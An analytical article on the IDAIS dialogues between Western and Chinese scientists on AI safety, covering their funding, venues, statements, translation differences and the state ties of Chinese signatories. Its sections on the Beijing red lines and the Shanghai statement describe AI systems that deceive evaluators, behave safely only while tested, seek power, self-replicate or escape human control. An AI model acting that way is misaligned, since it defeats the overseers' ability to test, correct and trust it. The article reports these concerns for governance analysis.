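# Joint AI safety statements by Western scientists and state-affiliated Chinese scientists

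## The five dialogues and the worry about legitimacy

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are closed meetings where scientists from China, the West and a few other countries discuss how advanced artificial intelligence might cause a catastrophe and what governments and companies should do about it. Every meeting ends with a public consensus statement that participants sign by name. Five have appeared since October 2023.

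China and the United States are among the leaders in building powerful AI systems, but their relations are poor, so they are unlikely to start cooperating on safety on their own. A statement that eminent researchers on both sides will sign therefore has some value. But many of the Chinese signatories are state-affiliated, meaning that a post, grant, advisory role or former office ties them, closely or loosely, to their government. A statement they sign with famous Western scientists may help reduce a shared danger, but it may also make an authoritarian government look better.

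### Conveners, organizer and money

Four computer scientists convened the first dialogue and have represented the series publicly ever since. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao, a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing, both hold the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Stuart Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) there. Ya-Qin Zhang, also at Tsinghua, was the founding dean of its Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR) and is a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu.

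The conveners lent their names to the first meeting, but others organized it. FAR.AI, a small American non-profit that researches how to make AI systems trustworthy, announced in *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) that it had organized and facilitated the meeting. Its partners were CHAI and the Ditchley Foundation, a British body that works for the renewal of democratic societies. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who had helped to develop the meeting, later founded the Safe AI Forum (SAIF), which has run the series since.

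SAIF began inside FAR.AI as a "fiscally sponsored project". In such an arrangement, an established charity receives and administers money for a project that does not yet have its own charitable status. FAR.AI declared the separation complete on 1 May 2025 in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025), but its page *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks* dates the spin-out to the second half of 2024. Either way, SAIF was still a FAR.AI project when it held the Beijing and Venice meetings. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, now sits on SAIF's board in a personal capacity.

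The donors on public record are private. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who finances much work on AI risk, gave $500,000 in 2024 for the general support of IDAIS, according to the grant list in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee*. The Packard Foundation, an American family foundation, gave $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026, according to its entry *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*, which is SAIF's legal name. There may well be other donors, and the grant records don't show who paid for what at the two meetings in China, where Chinese institutes were partners. SAIF accepts nothing from corporate AI labs, according to IDAIS, though people who work at such companies have signed IDAIS statements, including Sam Bowman of Anthropic in Venice and Zhang Peng, the head of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, in Beijing.

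### The five meetings

The table mostly follows the IDAIS website for the first four meetings. The London entry is based on Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a news item in Chinese and English from Zhang's institute.

| Dialogue | Date | Venue | Hosts | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 18–20 October 2023 | Ditchley Park, near Oxford | FAR.AI, with CHAI and the Ditchley Foundation | Global action on the risks of the most advanced AI |
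| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Aman Summer Palace | SAIF, with the Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI) | Red lines: things AI systems must never do or be built to do |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | Casa dei Tre Oci | SAIF, with the Berggruen Institute | Emergency preparedness and enforcing the red lines |
| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Shanghai | SAIF, with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory | AI systems that deceive people or escape their control |
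| London | 17–19 April 2026 | Royal Society | SAIF and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Cyberattacks and biological misuse with the help of AI |

Sources disagree on some of these dates. The IDAIS website dates the first meeting to 31 October 2023, but that is the date of CHAI's press release, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), which places the meeting "earlier this month". *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, gives the exact days. FAR.AI's announcement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), gives 6 September as the start of the Venice meeting, a day later than the IDAIS website does.

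*AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels's essay for the magazine *Noema*, makes a more consequential mistake by placing the first dialogue at Bletchley Park. The scientists met at Ditchley, and within weeks governments met at Bletchley Park for the British AI Safety Summit, where they adopted the Bletchley Declaration. The mistake is easy to make because the names sound alike and the meetings were so close together, but it confuses a text that private persons signed with one that states adopted, and whether that difference matters is disputed.

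The choice of venue is also political. In *International AI safety dialogues*, a handbook for organizers of such events, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) recommended neutral ground, such as Singapore or Switzerland, where neither side has more symbolic control. Heide also co-founded SAIF, and his own series has alternated between the two sides' territory, with three meetings in Britain and Italy, both American allies, and two in China. The partner in Beijing was BAAI, which the handbook describes as a quasi-government organization funded by the central government and the city. Meeting in China presumably made it easier for the scientists to present their statement to senior Chinese officials, as they did at both meetings there. Still, a Western scientist who visits Beijing as the guest of a state-funded institute is in a different position from one who meets the same colleagues in Geneva.

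### Speaking for oneself

IDAIS is what diplomats call a track II dialogue, a meeting of people from rival countries who do not officially represent their governments. The best-known precedent is the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Iron Curtain discussed nuclear weapons. In track I dialogues, governments send representatives who carry instructions and can make commitments. One example is the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", which the two governments agreed to create in September 2026, according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026), by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organization. Track 1.5 is a hybrid in which officials take part unofficially.

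People at a track II meeting may have close contacts in government, but by convention they speak in a personal capacity, most obviously because they have no mandate. Bengio cannot make promises on Canada's behalf, nor can Yao on China's, and it would mislead the others to talk as if they could. The lack of a mandate also makes the format useful, because someone who is not defending an official position can try out an idea that no foreign ministry has approved, and later drop it. The convention also protects participants. Guest and colleagues warn that officials at home may mistake a dialogue for an unauthorized attempt at foreign policy, and they advise facilitators to make clear that all participants represent only themselves. They also favour a rule that lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it, so that participants speak more freely and a good proposal is less likely to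 become controversial because of who first made it.

All this settles how others are to take a person's words, but it does not establish that the person is independent. The handbook acknowledges that Chinese participants will on average have closer government connections than American ones, which may limit what they can say and change how the others hear them. Some signatories from outside China also had official ties. Ong Chen Hui, who signed in Venice, was an assistant chief executive of the Singaporean government's Infocomm Media Development Authority. Karine Perset, who signed at Oxford, appears on the IDAIS website as an acting division head at the OECD, an organization of governments, but CHAI's 2023 list of signatories gives her name without a post. That omission would be consistent with her signing strictly as an individual, though few readers would notice it.

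IDAIS names its signatories, which is bolder than a track II group has to be. Such a group can keep its membership secret or publish a summary that names nobody. Guest and colleagues thought the choice was a close one, because secrecy lowers the political risk of attending, but participants whom the public can see working on safety may gain credibility from it. People read the IDAIS statements because of the signatories' reputations, and appearing on the same list also lends some of each signatory's reputation to the others.

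### What a government might gain

The worry comes from that second kind of lending. A legitimization cost is the standing or approval that an authoritarian government gains when others sign with it or with its affiliates. It counts as a cost only to people who object to the gain, as a dissident might. Somebody who thinks that China will only restrain its AI developers if the world treats it as a responsible power may welcome the gain.

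The handbook has no entry for the legitimacy objection. Guest and colleagues discuss three harms that a dialogue might do. It might excite participants about powerful AI more than it alarms them, spread technical know-how, or damage the influence of participants, whom outsiders may accuse of improper dealings with an adversary. The third harm is similar to the legitimacy objection, but it concerns what the Chinese and American participants stand to lose rather than what Beijing stands to gain. The week the handbook came out, people were already arguing over whether to meet with China at all. Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) reports that Liz Truss, a former British prime minister, had written to Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, urging him to reconsider China's invitation to the Bletchley summit and stressing the need to work with allies. The legitimacy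 objection goes further than a preference for allies, since it would apply even if China's participation proved helpful.

A government can gain in at least four ways, which are worth separating because different evidence bears on each. Their names are working labels.

*Recognition* is legitimacy that comes from being treated as an equal and responsible partner. Suppose a town sets up a food safety committee and gives a seat to a restaurant that inspectors have closed twice. Diners may conclude from the seat alone that the restaurant must be safe by now. A group photograph of the committee would give them nearly the same impression as a report.

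Wording matters for *endorsement* because a text can seem to approve a government's policies, or its way of governing AI, without mentioning either. If a doctor signs a leaflet recommending oats for breakfast, a cereal company whose slogan is "oats every morning" will welcome it, and some shoppers will conclude that the doctor recommends its brand. The leaflet names no brand, and its advice may be entirely right. A sound recommendation can therefore create an endorsement problem, but it would be odd to stop recommending things because Beijing already does them.

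*Omission* is the gain from what a joint text leaves out, as when a former employer's reference praises a bookkeeper's punctuality but doesn't mention the missing cash. This is the hardest channel to judge, because every short text leaves out almost everything. An omission misleads only if readers would expect the text to cover the subject. The use of AI to watch and control citizens is a fairly natural subject for a statement on AI risk, while a border dispute is not, and many subjects in between are debatable.

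A further concern is *reuse*, in which state bodies or media cite the foreign signatures for their own purposes after the signing. The signatories need not have agreed to this or even know about it. Not every later use deserves suspicion, though. According to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, Zhang said after the Venice meeting that many governments, including China's, had used the statements as a "critical and credible source of references" in making policy. A ministry that reads a safety proposal and adopts it is doing what the signatories hoped for. The worry about legitimacy applies when state bodies or media use the signatories' names to vouch for the ministry itself.

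Signatories have much more control over some of the four than others. They can redraft a sentence that sounds like an endorsement. They can also try to add one that repairs an omission, though a colleague with more to lose at home may then be unable to sign. They can avoid giving recognition only by staying away, though choosing another venue and host might reduce it. They have almost no control over how the text is reused once it is public.

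It also matters who within China gains. The party-state, meaning the Communist Party and the government it runs, might gain a reputation for responsibility. An institute such as BAAI might gain prestige that helps it recruit staff and win grants. A professor might gain standing abroad that gives their advice more weight at home. One of these may gain without the others. A scientist with more influence in Beijing could press for limits that the party leadership or Chinese companies would prefer to avoid, so someone who objects to the party-state gaining might not object to the scientist gaining. But an institute's prestige may also benefit the officials who fund it.

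Standing also depends on the audience. Chinese citizens might take foreign signatures as a sign that the world respects their government. People in third countries, who are deciding whose technology and rules to adopt, might see proof that China is a safe partner. Western publics might soften towards Beijing, or they might grow suspicious of the scientists, which would harm the cause of AI safety without benefiting the party-state. Evidence about one audience is a poor guide to another. For example, an article that only Tsinghua's own students and staff read can hardly shift opinion in Kenya.

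Guest and colleagues hoped that a public statement would show each country that experts in the other are also worried, so that neither neglects safety because it believes the other will not reciprocate. If a statement achieves some of that, it may be well worth a small legitimizing effect. But states have also signed joint texts themselves, which raises the question of whether statements by scientists achieve the same thing with fewer or greater drawbacks.

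A consensus statement by scientists could lend the Chinese government less legitimacy than a declaration by governments, or more. It could lend less because a scientist's signature doesn't commit any state to treat another as a partner, and a government can quickly disown it. It could lend more because governments are known to deal with regimes they dislike, so people may read little approval into an official signature, whereas scientists are supposed to say only what they believe. Gardels rests his hopes for IDAIS on "the ethical weight of a group of disinterested scientists", and an authoritarian government would find that kind of weight useful to borrow. The exchange may also be uneven if the signatories on one side are private persons and some on the other answer indirectly to the state.

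## What the statements say and leave out

The Oxford statement, which CHAI published in English and Chinese, has only six short paragraphs, but they contain most of the ideas that the later meetings developed. The signatories believed that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". They warned that AI might soon help terrorists to develop weapons of mass destruction and that future systems might escape human control altogether. They wanted governments to register all models above a certain level of capability, including copies of open-source models, to monitor large data centres and to require independent audits. They also wanted AI developers to spend at least a third of their research and development budgets on safety, and government agencies to fund safety research in at least the same proportion.

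The signatories recommended "clear red lines" and the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed one, but they did not specify where the lines should be. They also wrote that advanced systems should follow "appropriate norms and values" ("social norms and values" in the Chinese text). They did not specify who decides what those are, so a government that claims to speak for the whole of society could accept either wording.

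### Beijing: five red lines

Five months later, the scientists who met in Beijing drew some of the lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five:

- No AI system should be able to replicate or upgrade itself unless humans explicitly approve and help. Building a new system that is about as capable, or more so, counts too.
- No system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence".
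- No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- No system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it can cross, or is likely to cross, any of the other lines.

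The ban on deception helps enforce the other four bans. An emissions test is worthless if a car can detect it and run cleanly only while the test lasts. A safety test would be worthless for the same reason if an AI system could recognize it and behave safely only during the test.

The lines on copying, cyberattacks and deception prohibit abilities, even ones the system never uses. This is stricter than a ban on acts but harder to check, because a system that fails to do something in a test might manage it for a more persistent tester. Words such as "unduly" and "substantially" are also open to interpretation. A system that books extra computing time to finish a job has gained a little power, and the text has no measure of how much would be undue. The organizers' announcement, FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), omits these qualifiers. It describes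 a ban on systems that can "seek power or deceive their creators", which is broader than what the scientists signed.

About half of the statement concerns enforcement. Each country would register AI models and training runs above a threshold of computing power or capability, so that its government knew what developers were building and could stop dangerous models from spreading. National regulators would then adopt requirements that matched a global standard. International auditors would check whether each country's rules met the standard. A country that failed would lose access to global markets, which is the only real penalty in the text, and its companies might no longer be able to sell their AI abroad.

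Developers would have to use tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs to show that their systems will not cross the lines. The signatories also repeated the Oxford demand that developers and government funders devote a third of their research spending to safety.

The Beijing statement does not praise the policy of China or any other country. It could still endorse Chinese policy indirectly, by repeating the government's own positions. The 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative (*全球人工智能治理倡议*) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls for respect for national sovereignty and equal weight for development and security, and it opposes using AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs or social systems. The Beijing statement includes none of these positions. Both texts support international cooperation and AI that benefits everybody, but so do most documents on the subject,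 and an international audit of a country's domestic rules is hard to reconcile with a strict view of sovereignty.

The omissions are a more serious problem. Apart from weapons of mass destruction, the red lines mostly concern what an AI system might do of its own accord. The line on power-seeking covers the system's power, not its users' power. A government could use an obedient system to track every dissident in the country, or an army could let a drone choose its own targets, without crossing any of the five lines. This applies to Western police forces and armies as much as to Chinese ones. The signatories did call their list "non-exhaustive" and promised to add to it at later meetings.

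### Venice: safety as a public good

In economics, a public good is something people can benefit from without paying, and one person's benefit leaves no less for anyone else. The usual example is a lighthouse, which every shipowner wants but would prefer that others paid for. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) applies the idea to AI. If a Chinese laboratory discovers how to keep a powerful system under control, Brazilians are safer too, and if an American company skimps on safety, they share the danger. The statement concludes that states should cooperate on safety and keep that work separate from their competition over what AI can do.

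The first of their three proposals was emergency preparedness. Each state would set up an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents on its territory, and these authorities would draw up a global contingency plan together. An international body would make sure that every state adopted a few basic measures, such as registering models and setting "tripwires", which are warning signs that trigger an agreed response.

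A "safety assurance framework" would govern developers. It starts with early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model may be close to crossing a red line. Limited testing would be enough for a model below the threshold, but the developer of a model above it would have to submit a safety case before release. The statement defines a safety case as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. The signatories thought tests alone could not show this, because they give only a rough understanding of a model. Independent auditors would have access to the developer's staff, systems and records, and governments could require outside experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model further. Monitoring would continue after release, with automatic checks that shut a model down if somebody used it in conditions the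 safety case did not cover.

The third proposal calls for research on verification, because neither Washington nor Beijing will accept limits on its own developers if it cannot tell whether the other side is cheating. The signatories wanted methods that would let a state check a developer's claims without learning its secrets, and perhaps one day let states check each other's claims. They mentioned independent audits, software that records what developers have done, and mechanisms built into AI chips. The proposal would raise funding for this research to "a significant fraction" of what the world spends on AI development, which is weaker than the one-third share that the scientists had demanded in Oxford and Beijing.

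Unlike the Beijing statement, the Venice statement praises governments. The signatories described the two intergovernmental AI summits held by then and the AI safety institutes that states had founded as a result, and wrote that "these efforts are laudable and must continue". Little of this praise applies to the Chinese government. China had taken part in the Bletchley summit, but Britain convened it, and South Korea hosted the next one with British help. China also had no counterpart to the safety institutes yet. Concordia AI's newsletter *Special Edition* (2025) dates the public introduction of one, a coalition of institutions called the China AI Safety and Development Association, to February 2025. Concordia AI follows AI safety in China, and its chief executive signed the Shanghai statement.

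The title of the Venice statement is a better candidate for endorsement, because Chinese leaders use a similar phrase. According to Concordia AI, Chinese premier Li Qiang said in July 2025 that AI should be an international public good. The World AI Conference in Shanghai issued a Global AI Governance Action Plan that month containing the same idea, and Huanqiu's *人工智能全球治理行动计划* (2025) reproduces the plan in full. But the scientists had called AI *safety* a public good, while Li was talking about AI itself, and someone can believe that everyone benefits when other people's AI is safe without believing that developers should share their AI.

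The scientists had also used their phrase since Oxford, long before Li's speech. In Chinese, however, the two phrases have become more similar. The Chinese version of the Oxford statement calls AI safety a "common interest", whereas the Venice translation in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024) uses the same term for "public good" as the Action Plan. That term is the standard Chinese translation, and the earlier version was less accurate. Still, a Chinese reader who saw both phrases in the news could easily think they referred to the same policy.

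The Venice statement contains nothing on censorship, surveillance of citizens, human rights or military AI. It uses the word "privacy" only in connection with the verification methods.

### Shanghai: systems that deceive

Concordia AI points out that earlier statements had mostly described future risks, but in Shanghai the signatories wrote that some existing systems "demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". They claimed, in other words, that some systems can resist control and sometimes try to, and they supported this with case studies. They were more cautious about future systems, writing of increasing evidence that advanced ones "may deceive humans and escape our control".

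They called for developers to be required to show that their systems are safe, through rigorous evaluations, monitoring before and after release, and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. They also called for states to agree on verifiable global red lines for the behaviour of AI systems, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. The Beijing statement had already listed red lines, but making them verifiable is an important addition because a state gains little from a rival's promise that it cannot check.

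The signatories also wanted investment in "safe-by-design" AI, meaning systems built to be safe from the start rather than made safe by protections added later. The evidence of deception makes this more urgent, because the better a system is at behaving well only when watched, the less its developers learn from testing it.

This statement came closest in time and place to official Chinese policy. The scientists finished on 25 July 2025, and the World AI Conference opened in the same city the next day with Li's speech and the Action Plan. The plan includes risk assessments, emergency responses, shared platforms for safety testing and more spending on safety research, all of which IDAIS signatories had supported in some form. A reader comparing the two documents might well conclude that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and best-known foreign signatory in Shanghai, had approved the plan.

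But IDAIS signatories had proposed emergency plans in Venice ten months earlier, so the overlap does not show that they were following Beijing. The plan also lists respect for sovereignty among its principles and calls for countries to reduce and eliminate "technical barriers", a sensitive demand while the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China. None of the three Shanghai calls supports that demand.

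None of the three calls, as Concordia AI summarizes them, concerns censorship, surveillance, human rights or military use either. This omission is more noticeable because the statements focus on human control without specifying which humans are in control. A system that never deceived its operators would address the scientists' main worry even if those operators were secret police.

### London: one statement in two languages

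The London statement is narrower and more urgent. Its signatories expected that within a year "non-state actors with minimal capacity" would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that had previously required a state's resources. They wanted governments to protect critical infrastructure and develop their own ability to evaluate how well AI systems can hack. They also wanted a legal agreement, not just voluntary promises, to require testing before release and delay the release of dangerous models. Delay matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because nobody can recall them after release. Under their proposals, developers would give trusted defenders early access so they could fix weaknesses before attackers found them, and would verify the identity of people using the most capable models.

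The signatories expected biological misuse to come later. They recommended that developers remove the most dangerous biological knowledge from the training data for open-weight models. Under their proposals, governments would invest in defences such as air filtration and antiviral drugs, and would require companies that make DNA to order to check what their customers are ordering. The signatories also appealed to the AI industry's self-interest by comparing a catastrophe to Chernobyl, which damaged the reputation of nuclear power for decades.

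The text gives leading AI jurisdictions "a particular responsibility for coordination" and names the United States and China. This is closer to recognition than endorsement, since the text approves nothing that the Chinese government does. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported that the two governments proposed a system in September 2026 to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

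Tsinghua AIR published the statement in English and Chinese, and labelled the English text the original and the Chinese text the official translation. Most of the translation is close, but a few passages differ.

| Passage | English original | Chinese version, translated back |
|---|---|---|
| What states should do | "commit to prevention efforts" | commit to working together to prevent these threats |
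| Who counts as a non-state actor | Individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities with the intent and capacity to misuse AI | Actors without government authorization, either organized groups or individuals, with motives such as ideology and economic gain |
| What is at stake | Trillions of dollars and millions of lives | Up to hundreds of billions of dollars, and tens of millions of lives |
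| How states should evaluate AI | With "domestic capacity" | With *zizhu* capacity, meaning independent or self-directed |
| Damage from cyberattacks | "Some damage is now likely" | Some damage is now hard to avoid |

The word "together" makes the opening recommendation more cooperative in the Chinese version. A state could follow the English version by protecting its own hospitals and power stations, whereas the Chinese version calls for a joint effort. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), an English news item from Andrew Yao's institute, has a similar addition, "coordinated prevention efforts". The original also calls for "coordinated action" in the sentence just before it repeats the recommendation, so the translator has strengthened one sentence with an idea that the signatories had already approved elsewhere. The change might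 still be politically convenient, because Beijing likes to present itself as a champion of cooperation.

The difference between the definitions of non-state actors could matter more. Suppose an intelligence agency hires a private company to break into a foreign bank. Under the Chinese definition, the company is not a non-state actor, because a government authorized it. Under the English one, it might be, because it is a non-governmental entity that intends and is able to misuse AI. The Chinese wording more clearly excludes hackers who work for governments. This would suit any government that employs such companies, not only Beijing. It would also make little difference to the recommendations, because even the English text is about criminals and terrorists and includes no recommendation that states stop attacking each other.

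The figures look like a mistake. The Chinese version lowers the sum of money about tenfold and raises the number of lives by about as much, and it is hard to think of a political motive for doing both. Translators often make tenfold errors because Chinese counts large numbers in units of ten thousand and a hundred million rather than thousands and millions.

Chinese officials use the word *zizhu* when they talk about technological self-reliance. A Chinese official might therefore read the passage as support for that policy, whereas an American reading "domestic capacity" would think of something like a national testing laboratory. But *zizhu* is also an ordinary way to say that a country can do something by itself.

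Because of these differences, anyone who quotes the statement should check whether they have the Chinese or the English version. The differences do not show that somebody altered the text for Beijing's benefit. There is no public record of who translated it or whether the foreign signatories approved the Chinese wording. A translator who wanted to please the government would probably also have softened the sentence that gives China a special responsibility, but that sentence is intact.

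Differences also arise without any translation. Gardels reproduced the three Venice recommendations in English, but his version sets the funding target at a third of AI research and development, where the official text has "a significant fraction". It also defines a safety case differently, as a demonstration that the design has a low probability of causing harm. He may have worked from an earlier draft. If two English versions of one statement can differ on the funding target, a small difference in wording in a translation is weak evidence of political interference.

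### Whom the silence helps

The English texts of the Oxford, Beijing, Venice and London statements never mention censorship, human rights or the use of AI by armed forces, although the Beijing statement opposes AI that helps to design weapons of mass destruction. The only surveillance they mention is "biosurveillance", the monitoring of disease. They don't criticize Western governments either, whether for the vast data collection by American intelligence agencies or for the Pentagon's use of AI. Nor do they mention American export controls on chips, which a statement that served Beijing's interests would surely have criticized.

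Joint statements that mention neither side's abuses do not necessarily help both sides equally. Western governments face criticism from newspapers, courts and opposition parties, and often from the scientists themselves. Stuart Russell, for instance, has campaigned for years against autonomous weapons. A Chinese professor who publicly attacked censorship at home would take a much greater risk. Americans will therefore hear about their government's abuses whether or not a joint statement mentions them, but the Chinese public may hear very little about its own government's abuses.

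Many of the proposed remedies would also give governments more power over AI, but the statements don't discuss the limits of that power. The signatories wanted governments to register models, monitor data centres and be able to stop the distribution of dangerous systems, and in London they wanted companies to verify the identity of some users. These may be reasonable precautions in a country with independent courts, but a government that censors the internet could use the same register to keep out any model that answers questions about the 1989 Tiananmen massacre. This omission is harder to excuse than silence about an abuse unrelated to the proposals, because people who recommend new powers for the state might be expected to say something about their limits.

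The usual reply is that agreement is possible only if the text is narrow. A sentence about censorship in China would presumably have driven away most of the Chinese signatories, and a text about AI risk without them would be of little use to anyone who wants the two countries to cooperate. On this view, the scientists were right to leave human rights to other people, just as engineers negotiating a standard for aircraft doors do not discuss the politics of the countries where the planes will land.

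Other attempts to set red lines give this reply some support. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) has a longer list that includes human rights, lethal autonomous weapons, and manipulation and the safety of children. But The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, cautions that its specific red lines gathered "notable support" and do not represent full consensus. The list's breadth may have made consensus harder to reach, although the report does not establish that the human rights items divided the participants.

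More than 300 prominent people, however, have backed the *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, a global call for AI red lines launched during the 80th session of the United Nations General Assembly. It also covers disinformation and the manipulation of individuals, so people can evidently agree on a somewhat wider range of harms. But collecting signatures for a finished text is easier than negotiating one when some participants have much more to lose than others.

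A broader statement could still have been issued if some participants objected, because they could attend a dialogue without signing. Tsinghua AIR (2023) reported that only some of those present in Oxford had signed the statement. Adding a sentence would therefore have reduced the number of signatories, though it is impossible to tell by how many. No drafts are public, so nobody outside the meetings knows whether anyone proposed such an addition, and it would be unfair to assume that the Chinese participants blocked one.

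The reply is convincing for a sentence that criticizes China by name, but less convincing for a general one about the limits of government power. The London signatories, including Yao and Zhang, asked for "appropriate safeguards for user privacy" when companies monitor misuse, so they could evidently agree on at least one such limit. A mild sentence on military AI should also have been possible. In its own 2023 initiative, Beijing urged states, and large powers in particular, to be cautious and responsible about the military use of AI, and referred to people's rights and interests.

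But a vague sentence about rights might have made the legitimacy problem worse. The same initiative lists democracy and freedom among the values that all humanity shares, yet the Chinese government imprisons people who ask for them. If Bengio and Hinton had signed a similar phrase with Chinese colleagues, officials could have quoted it as proof that China and the West agree about human rights. A sentence would have to be specific to do any good, such as one opposing the use of model registration to suppress political speech. Whether a Chinese scientist could sign it depends on how much they have to fear from the state.

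## How close the Chinese signatories are to the state

Twenty-five people from Chinese institutions signed at least one of the statements from Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Most worked for organizations that the state runs or funds, and a few advised the government directly. As far as the published lists show, none was a serving minister or party official.

### Counting the ties

The names come from the signatory lists of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which include 13 people from Chinese institutions for Beijing, 11 for Venice and 15 for Shanghai. The Venice figure should probably be 12, because the list omits Ya-Qin Zhang, one of the four conveners. IDAIS's participant profiles mark him as a Venice signatory, and Tsinghua AIR reported that he attended, so the table includes him. The table sorts people by where they worked, not by nationality, and counts each person under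 one heading, though many had several ties.

| Kind of tie | Beijing | Venice | Shanghai | Different people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Former senior official | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Government adviser | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Present or past head of a state-backed institute | 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Other staff of such an institute | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| University academic | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Company executive or investor | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
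| Head of an independent organization | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 12 | 15 | 25 |

Eleven of the 25 Chinese signatories had a closer tie to the state than an ordinary university or company job. Tsinghua, Peking and Fudan universities are public, so a broader definition could add the seven academics, for a total of 18. The remaining seven are six people in business and Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI. The state-affiliated share is therefore 44% or 72%, depending on whether a job at a public university counts.

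### From vice minister to assistant professor

Fu Ying, who signed all three statements, has the strongest government background of the 25. She is a former vice minister of foreign affairs and now leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. The IDAIS lists give her name without any current or former post, so readers who don't know her might take her for a computer scientist. The lists also omit posts for three Western signatories, Dan Baer, Maria Eitel and Benjamin Prud'homme, so the omission isn't necessarily special treatment, but it leaves out more in her case than a missing job title usually would.

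Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua, also signed all three. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes him as an important external adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. He also chaired an expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology that published ethical norms for AI in 2021, including that AI should stay under human control at all times. When he signed a statement about human control in Shanghai four years later, he was agreeing with official guidance that his own committee had written, so it is hard to tell whether he was following the government's position or had shaped it.

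Zeng Yi, who signed in Beijing and Venice but does not appear on the Shanghai list, is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The State Council manages the academy directly, according to *Fueling China's Innovation*, a study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. *Yi ZENG* (2025), a speaker's profile from the Singaporean conference SCAI, lists him as a member of the national AI governance committee. Fox News mentioned his and Xue's links to the committee in 2026, when it reported criticism of the American senator Bernie Sanders for holding an event with them. Zeng is also dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, but he took up that post after the Beijing meeting. Applying current titles to the older statements makes some signatories look more official than they were when they signed.

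Three signatories were current or former leaders of BAAI, which co-hosted the Beijing meeting. Huang Tiejun was its chairman, and Wang Zhongyuan is listed as its director. Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman, had already handed over to Huang, as *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* shows. Zhang and Wang signed again in Venice, but Huang did not.

Two much less famous signatories, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, may have had the closest working ties to the state. Both signed in Shanghai and worked for the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Wei directed CAICT's AI institute. Concordia AI describes CAICT as a major state-affiliated think tank that evaluates AI systems, advises on policy and helps to set standards. Its staff do much of the work that civil servants would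 do in other countries, though they are not quite civil servants themselves.

Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, is not on the list of signatories, although his laboratory co-hosted the Shanghai meeting and IDAIS named him as a prominent attendee. Two of his researchers, Lu Chaochao and Fu Jie, are on the list. Zhou's absence is some evidence that officials were not telling the heads of state-backed institutes to sign, since he would have been an obvious person to tell.

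BAAI, CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which employ some of the signatories, all test AI models. Singer and colleagues report that such tests check for problems ranging from helping someone make dangerous chemicals to producing output that China considers harmful to its national image. So a CAICT manager who signs the same call for rigorous safety evaluations as Geoffrey Hinton may have a broader idea of safety than Hinton does.

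The university academics had looser ties to the state, though these also varied. Andrew Yao runs a Tsinghua institute whose elite undergraduate class has supplied talent to many of China's leading AI start-ups, and in 2024 Xi Jinping sent him a public letter praising his scientific work. Yang Yaodong was an assistant professor at Peking University who led a small group studying how to make AI systems do what people intend. Although Yang's views are a poor guide to what the party leadership thinks, both men worked in a system where, according to Singer and colleagues, university presidents are generally party officials and research priorities follow national goals.

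Several signatories work in business. Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI, Li Hang of ByteDance, Tian Tian of the AI security company RealAI and the investor Edward Tian signed in Beijing. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist and a Tsinghua professor, signed in Venice. Tian Tian also signed in Shanghai, as did Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the start-up Stepfun. The companies are private, but Guest and colleagues think the Chinese government probably has more political influence over companies than the American government does.

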